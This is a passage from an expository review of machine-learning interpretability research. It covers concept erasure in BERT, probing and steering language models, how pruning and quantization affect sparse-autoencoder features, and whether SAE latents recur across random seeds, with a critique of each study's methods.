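BERT has only 768 dimensions at each layer, so removing 738 directions leaves very little of the representation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for three of the properties. INLP needed between 240 and 779 projections for each property, while the newer methods needed one per class, between 12 and 45. The figures below are again for visible words, with an original accuracy of 94.1%.

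| Property removed | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine word classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse word classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

Removing dependency labels with LEACE lowered performance by 7 points instead of 85. Mean projection lowered it somewhat more than LEACE but far less than INLP. In this repeat, INLP also failed its control for two properties, because removing random directions lowered performance more than removing the targeted ones.

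Most of the original damage therefore seems to have come from removing other information. BERT does use these properties, since removing them still does more damage than removing random directions, but it depends on them much less than the first experiment suggested. The damage could also be smaller because LEACE changes so little that it may leave more non-linear traces for the output step to use, even though linear probes did little or no better than guessing afterward. The comparison with random directions is also only modest evidence that BERT uses the properties, because the control removes just 12 to 45 of 768 dimensions.

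Later layers of a network can still encode a concept that was erased at an earlier one. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse word classes from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. Removal from a layer in the second half lowered it by 17 to 46 points. Removal from early layers had a larger effect when the word was hidden. After removal from the second layer, later probes reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, not far above the 32% expected from guessing. How much an erasure removes therefore depends on the layer and on whether later layers can find the information elsewhere.

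### Properties that the task makes useless

A network might encode a property because its task requires it, or because its inputs contain it. Ravichander and colleagues separated these explanations in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, mentioned earlier. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and they encoded linguistic properties that this task did not require. Much of the information about these properties came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks took as input, not from training on the task. In artificial versions of the task, networks encoded properties well above chance even when the properties varied at random.

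Losing such a property should not reduce the network's performance. One simple reason some deletions do no harm is that the network had inherited a concept its task didn't require.

A probe's accuracy also doesn't show where a network uses a property. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes an exploratory appendix comparing probing with intervention in OLMo-3 7B, an open language model with 32 layers. Probes separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones best at layer 10, but intervening at layer 0 had the largest effect on the model's output. The appendix describes this comparison as uncontrolled, and probe scores at many layers were so close to perfect that the best layer changed with the random seed.

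### Erasure that improves a network

Removing a concept can also improve a network's performance. Marks and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to recognise people's occupations from short biographies, using data in which gender and occupation were perfectly correlated. They then inspected the SAE latents that influenced the classifier and removed those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier became more accurate on biographies in which gender did not predict occupation.

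A classifier that relied on gender alone would score 100% on such training data and 50% on a balanced test set with two occupations. Removing gender would sharply lower its accuracy on the training data but not on the test set, where accuracy would rise if the classifier had also learned something about the occupations themselves. Whether removing a concept lowers accuracy therefore depends on the test data as well as on the network.

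*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) pursues a similar aim by penalising a classifier during training for relying on an unwanted direction. Accuracy on the group that the classifier handles worst was about 90% when the penalised direction was the difference between class averages, and about 80% when it came from a logistic probe trained on the same data. The paper explains the gap as a difference between reading a concept and writing it. Likewise, in the two-unit example, a − b is the best way to detect a noun, but the concept itself changes only unit a.

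### Concepts that occur together

Erasing one concept can damage another that tends to occur with it. Suppose a classifier's inputs are half women and half men. Of the women, 80% are nurses and 20% are surgeons. Of the men, 20% are nurses and 80% are surgeons. One unit outputs 1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and a second outputs 1 for women and −1 for men.

Deleting the gender unit would leave the occupation unit untouched, but a linear classifier could still predict a person's gender from their occupation. LEACE has to prevent this, so it also changes the occupation unit until its average is the same for men and women.

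| Group | Occupation unit before | Occupation unit after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurses | 1 | 1.6 |
| Female surgeons | −1 | −1.6 |
| Male surgeons | −1 | −0.4 |

The most common groups, female nurses and male surgeons, are now closer together and easier to confuse. The occupation unit also now carries new information about gender, and among nurses it separates men from women perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes equal averages over the whole data set, which LEACE provides, from equal averages within each class of the task.

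A method called SPLINCE addresses the first problem by preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label while erasing the concept under the same linear condition. In this example, it would restore the strength of the occupation signal, although male and female nurses would still differ. It could not work if gender and occupation correlated with the activations along exactly the same direction.

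A fall in performance after erasure may come from damage to a neighbouring concept. When Elazar and colleagues gave the missing labels back to BERT's output step and retrained it, its performance recovered. This is some evidence that the labels themselves had mattered, but retraining may also have taught the output step to use the labels in place of whatever else INLP had removed.

### Suppressing a probe's direction

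BERT is small and old by current standards, and erasure tests on it may not carry over to models that write text. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) mentions an experiment on language models with about one billion parameters. It used a penalty during training instead of a projection afterwards. The penalty reduced activations along a probe's direction for a persona trait by 3.07 standard deviations, but judges' scores for the model's behaviour changed by no more than 0.01 on a ten-point scale.

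*Output Dilution* attributes this to redundancy, because a model of this size has enough room to encode the trait along other directions, at right angles to the probe's. These directions would be redundant in the same way as the two dog detectors. The account is only a few lines long, however, and the companion paper it cites, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, does not describe the experiment. Without the prompts, the judge's instructions or a control, it is hard to know how far to trust the result.

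Redundancy is only one possible explanation. The model may never have used the probe's direction, and so needed no backup. Or it may have started with a single copy and moved it during training, since a penalty, unlike a projection, lets the weights adapt. A new probe, trained after the suppression, could show whether the trait was still readable. To test whether a second copy already existed or the first one moved, an experimenter could project the first direction out of the original model without retraining it. If behaviour then changed, the original model had depended on that direction.

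Steering a model along a readable direction can fail. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model was about to answer correctly, and tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the model's activations, including the probe's own weights and the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. The outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently improved success on new questions. One learned direction raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, and correctness is a hard concept to steer. A model might well use an internal sign that it is about to fail, but changing that sign would not supply the knowledge it lacks.

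In another case, training against probes did change behaviour. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another, and scored toxicity with probes instead of a text classifier. The resulting models were 35–40% less toxic than the original, but they produced 27–36% more toxic outputs than a model trained with the text classifier. This training may have worked because preference training changes which responses the model is likely to write, whereas a penalty on activations can succeed without changing the text.

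A probe may also have picked up something that merely accompanies the concept. One way to check is to test the probe on examples that lack the original cues. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. Probes of OLMo-2 1B, trained on three kinds of sentence, reached 84.8% accuracy on a fourth kind that shared almost none of the key words, compared with 59.8% for a classifier that only counted words. This makes it much more likely that the probe detects something about morality, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

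### Redundancy across experts

*Output Dilution* looks for redundancy in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to eight of them. If a few experts specialised in moral content, a developer could remove or retrain just those.

Reblitz-Richardson trained 1,024 probes, one on the output of each expert in each layer, to tell morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. All but four scored above 75%. At the layer with the best average, every probe scored above 84%, and the mean was 93%. The router treated the two kinds of sentence almost the same. These results suggest that moral information is present throughout the model, and that removing any one expert should make little difference to it.

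The probes may overstate the redundancy. Reblitz-Richardson obtained the outputs by bypassing the router and feeding the same averaged activations to all 64 experts in a layer. If the moral information is already in that shared input, each expert need only pass some of it on, and even an untrained expert might do so. The sentences were also fairly easy to sort by vocabulary, since a classifier that counts words gets 86% on the same set. Finally, the model combines the outputs of only eight experts for each token, so 64 readable outputs don't amount to 64 spare copies.

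The information was also easy to disrupt, despite its many copies. When Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, probes on OLMoE failed at about a quarter of the noise level that probes on OLMo-2 1B, a comparable model without experts, could withstand. *Output Dilution* attributes this to the experts' combined output, which is on average 74 times smaller than the output of the corresponding part of OLMo-2, so the same amount of noise disrupts it more. These comparisons all measure how well a probe reads moral content. Reblitz-Richardson did not remove any experts, so the study did not test whether OLMoE's behaviour would survive the loss of particular ones.

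## What pruning and other compression destroy

Engineers compress neural networks to save memory and computation. They try to discard as much of a network as possible while keeping its score, so their work tests on a large scale whether a network can lose features without losing performance. Unlike an ablation experiment, compression changes millions of weights at once, and nobody chooses in advance which features to remove.

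### Four ways to shrink a network

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and the share of zeros is the network's sparsity. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Engineers often retrain the remaining weights to recover accuracy.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, so each weight has to be rounded more coarsely. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.31. Six bits allow 31 positive steps of 0.01, and a weight of 0.123 becomes 0.12. Four bits allow only seven positive steps of about 0.044, and the same weight becomes 0.133.

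Distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The small network starts with its own weights, so if it lacks a feature, it never formed that feature. This may have happened in Sarkar and Deka's narrow models.

Engineers can also merge two units that do almost the same job into one. This is milder than the merging of fur and ears described earlier, because if the units are identical, merging them erases no difference.

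### Counting concepts in a pruned classifier

An early study, *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019), suggested that pruning leaves concepts intact. Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet and counted the units that matched a concept. For each unit, they marked the parts of test images where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared these regions with regions that people had labelled as particular colours, textures, objects or scenes. A unit matched a concept if the two regions overlapped on more than 5% of the total area they covered. This standard is lenient, since two regions of equal size need to share only about a tenth of their area.

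Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights remained and accuracy was unchanged. Among 2,048 units in the last group of layers, neither the number that matched a concept nor the number of different concepts they matched had fallen. Both numbers then declined gradually, but the losses stayed small until over 90% of the weights were gone. Accuracy began to fall at about the same point. Objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts.

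The pruned networks had as many units as the original and nearly a full course of training to form new features, so the number of units matching a concept could stay steady even if many individual units gained, lost or changed concepts. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the units that had originally matched a concept still matched one, but only about 70% of these matched the same concept as before, or about 56% of the original concept units. The experiment shows that a sparse network can learn about as many recognisable concepts as a dense one, but not that a trained network's features survive pruning.

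### Merging duplicate units

Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, looked for units that could replace one another. They measured the distance between units m and n in the same layer as

D = ‖inₘ − inₙ‖² + ‖outₘ − outₙ‖²

where "in" is the list of weights coming into a unit and "out" is the list of weights leading from it to the next layer. Their method repeatedly finds close pairs and replaces each with a single unit whose incoming weights are the sum of the pair's.

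Merging two identical units doesn't change the input to the next layer. Suppose two ReLU units have the same incoming weights and no bias, so both output z, and the next layer multiplies each output by v. Together they contribute 2vz. The merged unit has doubled incoming weights, so it outputs 2z and also contributes 2vz. If the units are only similar, each merger adds a small error.

Chen and colleagues report that equivalent units are common in image classifiers such as VGG16, and that merging them without retraining reduces the number of parameters with little effect on performance. Larger networks contained more duplicates. These mergers remove spare copies, like one of the two dog detectors in the earlier example, so they are weak evidence that a network can do without the content those copies encode. Chen and colleagues also found that among networks with the same structure, those with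 more distinct features performed better.

The small difference between two near-duplicate units may matter. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network can depend on a feature that accounts for very little of the variance in its activations. Merging two units that differ mainly in such a feature would erase it, and average accuracy would hardly change if the network needed the feature for only a few inputs.

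### Losses behind a stable average

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, tested whether a stable average hides damage of this kind. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, removing weights gradually during training. They also quantized trained networks. They then tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy, and listed the images on which the 30 compressed networks' most common prediction differed from that of the uncompressed networks.

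| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 50% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but 170 classes diverged from the average. Some did better than the average class, but the losses were larger than the gains. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression preserves overall accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on a few classes.

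Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance level, so chance alone would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes. The smallest figures in the table, 68 classes at 30% sparsity and 58 after rounding to 16 bits, are not far above that. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes a network, yet it changed the answer on about 2,000 images, which suggests that the network was already nearly undecided on many of them. The evidence for uneven damage is much stronger at 70% and 90% sparsity, where average accuracy had also started to slip.

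The affected images were already difficult. Uncompressed networks correctly classified only 40% of a sample of them, compared with 77% of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones compression had affected.

| Description | Affected images | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab | 43.6% | 8.9% |
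| Shows several objects | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Has a wrong or inadequate label | 20.1% | 8.9% |

We would expect the large gap for fine distinctions if pruning merged the features that separate similar classes, as coarse labels seem to have done with crabs and lobsters in Yang and colleagues' experiments. But Hooker and colleagues measured only the networks' answers, so they could not tell whether the networks had lost these features or used them less reliably. Some changed answers may not reflect a loss. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one label to the other may still recognise both.

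Pruned networks also performed worse on blurred or noisy photographs and on a collection of naturally confusing ones, which are rare in ordinary test sets.

### Rounding a language model's weights

Recent studies of language models measure the damage to each SAE latent instead of each class. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same 500,000 tokens through Gemma-2-2B, an open language model, and through quantized copies of it. Duan then applied an SAE trained on the original model to the layer 12 activations of every copy. For each latent, Duan correlated its activations in the original with those in the copy, and counted it as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

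The table gives the change in perplexity twice, because the result depended on how much preceding text the model could see.

| Bits per weight | Perplexity, short passages | Perplexity, longer passages | Latents surviving | Latents damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | +0.8% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | −6.5% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | −3.5% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | not measured | 27.7% | 5.9% |
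| 4 | +46.1% | not measured | 12.4% | 54.7% |

With seven bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, although almost a fifth of the latents did not survive. With six bits, nearly half did not survive, and perplexity rose or fell depending on the length of the passages.

"Failed to survive" overstates what happened at six bits. No latent was damaged, and the average correlation was 0.89, just below the cut-off, so the latents were blurred but still present. The share that survives also depends heavily on the cut-off. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, 80% of latents survived at six bits with a cut-off of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95.

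The share of latents that survive depends even more on the layer. At layer 2 of the same six-bit Pythia model, 99.95% of latents survived, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. Rounding errors from each layer feed into the next, so less error may have built up by layer 2. Perplexity is measured for the whole model, so the same perplexity can occur with very different survival rates at different layers.

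The perplexity figures are also odd. The original Gemma model scored 459 on short passages and 46 on longer ones. In a separate pruning study, Borobia and colleagues call a similar figure of 410 for the same model anomalously high. An improvement on such a poor starting score may be weak evidence of how well the model would write in normal use. Duan suggests that mild rounding might usefully correct the model, but did not test this.

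Duan also pruned about 16% of Gemma's weights, which raised perplexity by roughly as much as six-bit rounding did on short passages. Ranking the latents by damage gave almost the same order for pruning as for rounding, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A latent's peak activation in the original model was the best single predictor of whether it survived rounding. At six bits, 5% of latents in the quarter with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. Both kinds of compression add errors to the activations, and these errors obscure weak signals more easily than strong ones.

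### Choosing which weights to remove

A small weight can matter a lot if its input is large. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input is usually about 10, while another is 0.5 and its input is usually about 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which changes the unit's total by about 1. Removing the larger one would have changed it by only about 0.05.

A method called Wanda avoids this mistake by multiplying each weight by the typical size of its input before deciding what to remove. SparseGPT, another method, also takes account of correlations between inputs. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, describe all three methods as attempts to keep one quantity small,

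ε² = average of ‖ΔW·x‖²

where ΔW is the change in a layer's weights and x is its input. This is the average squared change in the layer's output. They prove that if an existing SAE responds smoothly to small changes, ε² limits how much worse it can become at reconstructing the activations.

They then pruned half the weights in each of four language models and tested existing SAEs on the pruned models. The figures below are averages over all the layers of Gemma-2-2B. The first column of scores measures how well the SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's outputs, with 1 as a perfect score. The second measures how well removing chosen latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue, as SHIFT did with gender. The third measures whether removing the latents for one class harms a classifier's performance on that class but not on the others.

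| Pruning method | Reconstruction | Removing a misleading cue | Selective removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.987 | 0.284 | 0.045 |
| Magnitude | 0.968 | 0.182 | 0.013 |
| Wanda | 0.987 | 0.250 | 0.033 |
| SparseGPT | 0.986 | 0.230 | 0.033 |

After magnitude pruning, the reconstruction score fell by only 2%, but the score for removing a misleading cue fell by 36% and the score for selective removal by 71%. Wanda and SparseGPT did much less harm. In theory SparseGPT should do better, but Wanda scored slightly higher on all three measures. The pattern was less clear in other models. In Mistral-7B, magnitude pruning did not lower the score for removing a misleading cue, though the score for selective removal fell by more than half.

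None of these scores measures how well the pruned model performed. Gupte and colleagues report perplexities of 212 for Gemma after pruning with Wanda and 141 with SparseGPT. They don't give a figure for the unpruned model, but if it was close to the 46 that Duan measured on longer passages, even the gentler methods did serious harm. When Gupte and colleagues pruned early layers less and later layers more, while keeping the total amount of pruning the same, perplexity fell to 148 with Wanda and 98 with SparseGPT.

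Duan used SAEs trained on the original model, as did Gupte and colleagues. If pruning slightly rotates a feature's direction, an SAE trained before pruning will detect it less well even though the model still has the feature. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that an SAE trained on the original model could interpret the compressed one, but slightly less well than an SAE trained on the compressed model. So some of the apparent feature loss in these studies may come from a mismatch between the SAE and the model.

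### Training a new SAE on the pruned model

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, avoided that mismatch by training new SAEs after pruning. They pruned three language models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B) to sparsity levels of up to 60%, using magnitude pruning and Wanda, and did not retrain the models afterward. Each SAE had between 9,216 and 18,432 latents, of which exactly 64 could be active on each token.

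A latent in the unpruned model's dictionary counted as surviving if it and a latent in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's closest match in direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). In Gemma 3, 73% of latents survived when magnitude pruning removed 20% of the weights, and 1.2% survived when it removed 60%. With Wanda, 84% and 17% survived at the same pruning levels.

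They then divided the latents into fifths by how often they were active. In nearly every condition, rare latents survived better than frequent ones.

| Model | Pruning | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rarest fifth surviving | Most frequent fifth surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 30% | 17.7 | 20.9 | 95.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda, 50% | 17.7 | 53.1 | 91.3% | 22.9% |
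| Llama 3.2 1B | Magnitude, 50% | 17.7 | 2,583 | 77.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda, 30% | 410 | 489 | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude, 30% | 410 | 2,359 | 26.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude, 30% | 64 | 333 | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 30% | 64 | 822 | 85.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda, 50% | 64 | 34,020 | 65.2% | 0.6% |

Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent latents carry generic information, such as common grammatical patterns, which depends on weights that many features share. Pruning is then likely to remove some of those weights. Rare latents would depend on more specialised sets of weights that overlap less.

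Pruning raised perplexity in every condition in the study. The smallest rise was 18%, for Llama with 30% of its weights removed by Wanda. Removing 30% of Gemma 3's weights by magnitude multiplied its perplexity by five. The study therefore cannot show that a network can lose features without losing performance.

The paper's results suggest that latents can survive when performance does not. When magnitude pruning removed half of Llama's weights, perplexity rose to 2,583, which makes the model useless as a language model, but 77% of its rarest latents still had a match. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, Wanda preserved more latents than magnitude pruning but raised perplexity more. The paper says that Wanda consistently gave better perplexity, but in its figures for Gemma 3 at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity, magnitude pruning did better.

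An SAE can also reconstruct activations well when the model itself no longer works. A ready-made SAE for Gemma 3 still accounted for 97.6% of the variance in the activations after Wanda removed half the weights and perplexity reached 34,020. If Gemma 3 has a dominant direction like the one Delisle and Tan found in other language models, an SAE could reconstruct nearly all of the variance and still miss information that the model's performance depends on.

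### Whether a shared seed inflates survival

An SAE's latents start in directions set by a random seed. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on the same model, fewer than 4% of latents matched. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that 30% matched in a larger SAE, using a different matching method. Borobia and colleagues use their own figure as a baseline. Survival after mild pruning is 18 to 29 times higher, so they conclude that it reflects the effects of pruning and not the randomness of SAE training.

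That conclusion doesn't follow if the two SAEs in each comparison had the same seed. Comparisons between conditions in the paper use seed 0 as the reference, which apparently means that both SAEs started from the same random directions. If so, the shared start may explain much of the high survival rates. Two SAEs with different seeds matched on only 2.3% of latents in unpruned Llama, but the match between unpruned Llama and Llama with half its weights removed by Wanda was 71%. A pruned model can hardly resemble the original more than the original resembles itself, so most of this difference probably comes from the seed.

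The same problem could produce the advantage of rare latents. Training adjusts a latent's direction only on tokens where the latent is active, so a rare latent receives fewer adjustments and may stay closer to its starting direction. If it does, and it started in the same direction in both SAEs, the two versions will match even if neither has found a real feature of the model. Low reconstruction error would not rule this out. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Bright Liu trained SAEs on a small model that does arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but agreement between seeds kept growing for more than 1,000 passes.

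Starting from the same seed does not guarantee that features will match once the activations have changed enough, since survival in Gemma 3 fell to 1.2% after the heaviest magnitude pruning. Comparisons between Wanda and magnitude pruning are fairer than the survival rates themselves, because both methods benefit from the shared seed. But a survival rate of 95.7% does not mean that the pruned model kept 95.7% of its rare features.

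Borobia and colleagues could check this without training anything new, because they trained at least three SAEs for each condition. They could match an SAE trained on the unpruned model with one seed to an SAE trained on the pruned model with another. If survival fell to 2% or 3%, the seed would account for nearly all of the original survival. They could also measure how far each latent had moved from its starting direction, and compare rare and frequent latents that had moved equally far.

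Duan's results are some independent evidence that rare latents survive compression better than frequent ones. Duan used a single SAE for both versions of each model, so the seed could not affect the comparison, and frequent latents were still more vulnerable to both rounding and pruning. But Duan excluded every latent active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, which removed more than half of Gemma's dictionary. The evidence therefore doesn't cover the rarest latents, where a shared seed would matter most.

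### Whether surviving latents matter more

Borobia and colleagues conclude that whether a latent survives pruning does not predict its importance. They tested whether surviving latents have more influence on a model's output, as they should if pruning keeps what the model needs, by comparing the 100 latents with the best matches and the 100 with the worst. They set each latent to zero, passed the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the model, and measured how far the output probabilities moved from those of the original model. In unpruned Gemma 3, the average change was 0.695 for the latents that survived best and 0.696 for those that survived worst. The two groups differed by no more than 1.2% in all six comparisons.

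The test probably could not have detected a difference. The measured change includes the SAE's reconstruction error, which was large, since the SAEs for unpruned Gemma 3 failed to account for 37% of the variance. This error is the same whichever latent the experimenter removes. Suppose it contributes 0.690 to the measured change, removing an important latent adds 0.005, and removing an unimportant one adds 0.001. The results would be 0.695 and 0.691, which differ by only 0.6%, although one latent matters five times as much as the other.

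Most of the removed latents would also have been inactive on most tokens, and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. Only 64 of Gemma 3's 9,216 latents are active on a given token, so the average latent is active on 0.7% of tokens. It would be fairer to subtract the effect of the complete reconstruction, as Delisle and Tan did, and to test each latent on text where it is active.

There is some evidence that stable latents matter more. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that latents that reappear in independently trained SAEs carry most of the signal relevant to a model's predictions. But this is stability across SAE training runs, and a latent that is stable in this sense might still be vulnerable to pruning.

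### Rare latents and rare examples

Hooker and colleagues found that compressing a network does the most harm on unusual images, while Borobia and colleagues found that rare latents survive best. These findings seem to conflict only if unusual images depend mainly on rare latents.

A sentence about a minor historical figure might activate one latent for that person, but it also activates latents for grammar, names, dates and places. In the SAEs of Borobia and colleagues, 64 latents are active on every token, and most of them will tend to be common latents because those are active more often. Degrading the common latents therefore affects every sentence, including those about rare subjects, even if the latent for the historical figure is intact.

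Whether compression changes a model's answer depends on how far that answer's score led the alternatives. Suppose a classifier gets every image right, and the correct answer leads by 4 points for typical images and 0.5 points for unusual ones. If compression adds random errors to the lead with a standard deviation of 1 point, the answer changes for about 0.003% of typical images but 31% of unusual ones. If 5% of the images are unusual, overall accuracy falls by only about 1.5 percentage points. The unusual images are affected more even though the errors have the same distribution for every image and compression has removed no feature specific to the unusual ones.

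An SAE could also miss the rarest features. Borobia and colleagues trained theirs on 1.5 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would appear about 15 times. The SAE might never form a latent for it, in which case pruning could destroy the feature without changing the survival rate.

The two findings also come from very different networks. Hooker and colleagues pruned image classifiers gradually, so the remaining weights could adjust, while Borobia and colleagues pruned language models in one step with no retraining. A direct test would be to prune a single model, measure its loss separately on common and unusual text, and check which latents changed on the passages where the loss rose most.

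## Different features at equal performance

Ablation and pruning remove parts of a single trained network. Researchers can also compare two systems that score equally well. If the two use different features, neither system's set of features was necessary for that score.

Some researchers fit several SAEs to one network and check whether the dictionaries contain the same latents. Others train several networks on one task and check whether the networks contain the same features. Only the second comparison tests which features a network can lack without performing worse. In the first, the network stays the same, so any differences between the dictionaries come from the SAEs.

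### How many latents recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared. In the larger SAEs mentioned earlier, which had about 131,000 latents and were trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they compared nine seeds for Pythia instead of two, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one SAE.

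Some of the unshared latents are easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that GPT-style models can detect these abbreviations in case citations.

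*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports the largest experiment of this kind, comparing 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About half of the latents had a match in at least 95% of the others, while about 10% had a match in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable group, but its share levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with a softer sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents but explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%.

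The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data often reconstructed the activations nearly as well. For one common SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, however, only 2% of latents matched those of the 500-million-token SAE after training on 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

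| Study | Model | Latents per SAE | What differed | Latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | About 131,000 | Seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Seed | 42% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Seed | About 75% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 or 65,536 | Training data (50 or 500 million tokens) | 29% |

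All of these studies used a threshold of 0.7, but the GPT-2 study applied it only to decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass. Its dictionaries were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

The figures from Ghosh and colleagues may overstate reproducibility. In two of their three printed examples of matched latents, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (2,782 in one example and 1,507 in the other). With so many latents, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random directions. Shared starting directions could inflate agreement, as they may have in the pruning study by Borobia and colleagues.

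### Why equally good dictionaries disagree

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations equally well without sharing any latents. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, like the hour hand of a clock. One SAE has three latents that point towards 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. Every point on the circle lies between two of these directions, so a mixture of two latents reconstructs it exactly. A second SAE, with latents that point towards 2, 6 and 10 o'clock, also reconstructs every point exactly. Each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart in the other SAE (a cosine similarity of 0.5), so the two SAEs have no latents in common.

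In this example, the SAEs all find the plane that contains the circle and differ only in how they divide it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds a similar pattern in GPT-2. Individual unstable latents rarely recurred across seeds, but together they occupied nearly the same region of activation space each time. The paper also tests the explanation on artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, while latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

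The earlier finding that stable latents matter most to a model's predictions comes from the same study. It compared the damage from removing random groups of stable latents with the damage from removing unstable ones. The unstable groups were four times as large, because unstable latents fire less often. Removing them still did much less harm to reconstruction and next-token loss. Unstable latents mostly respond to word fragments, punctuation and capital letters. Removing them could still matter on the few tokens where they are active.

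### Splitting and absorption

SAEs also differ because their training rewards short descriptions, whether or not each latent corresponds to one of the network's own features.

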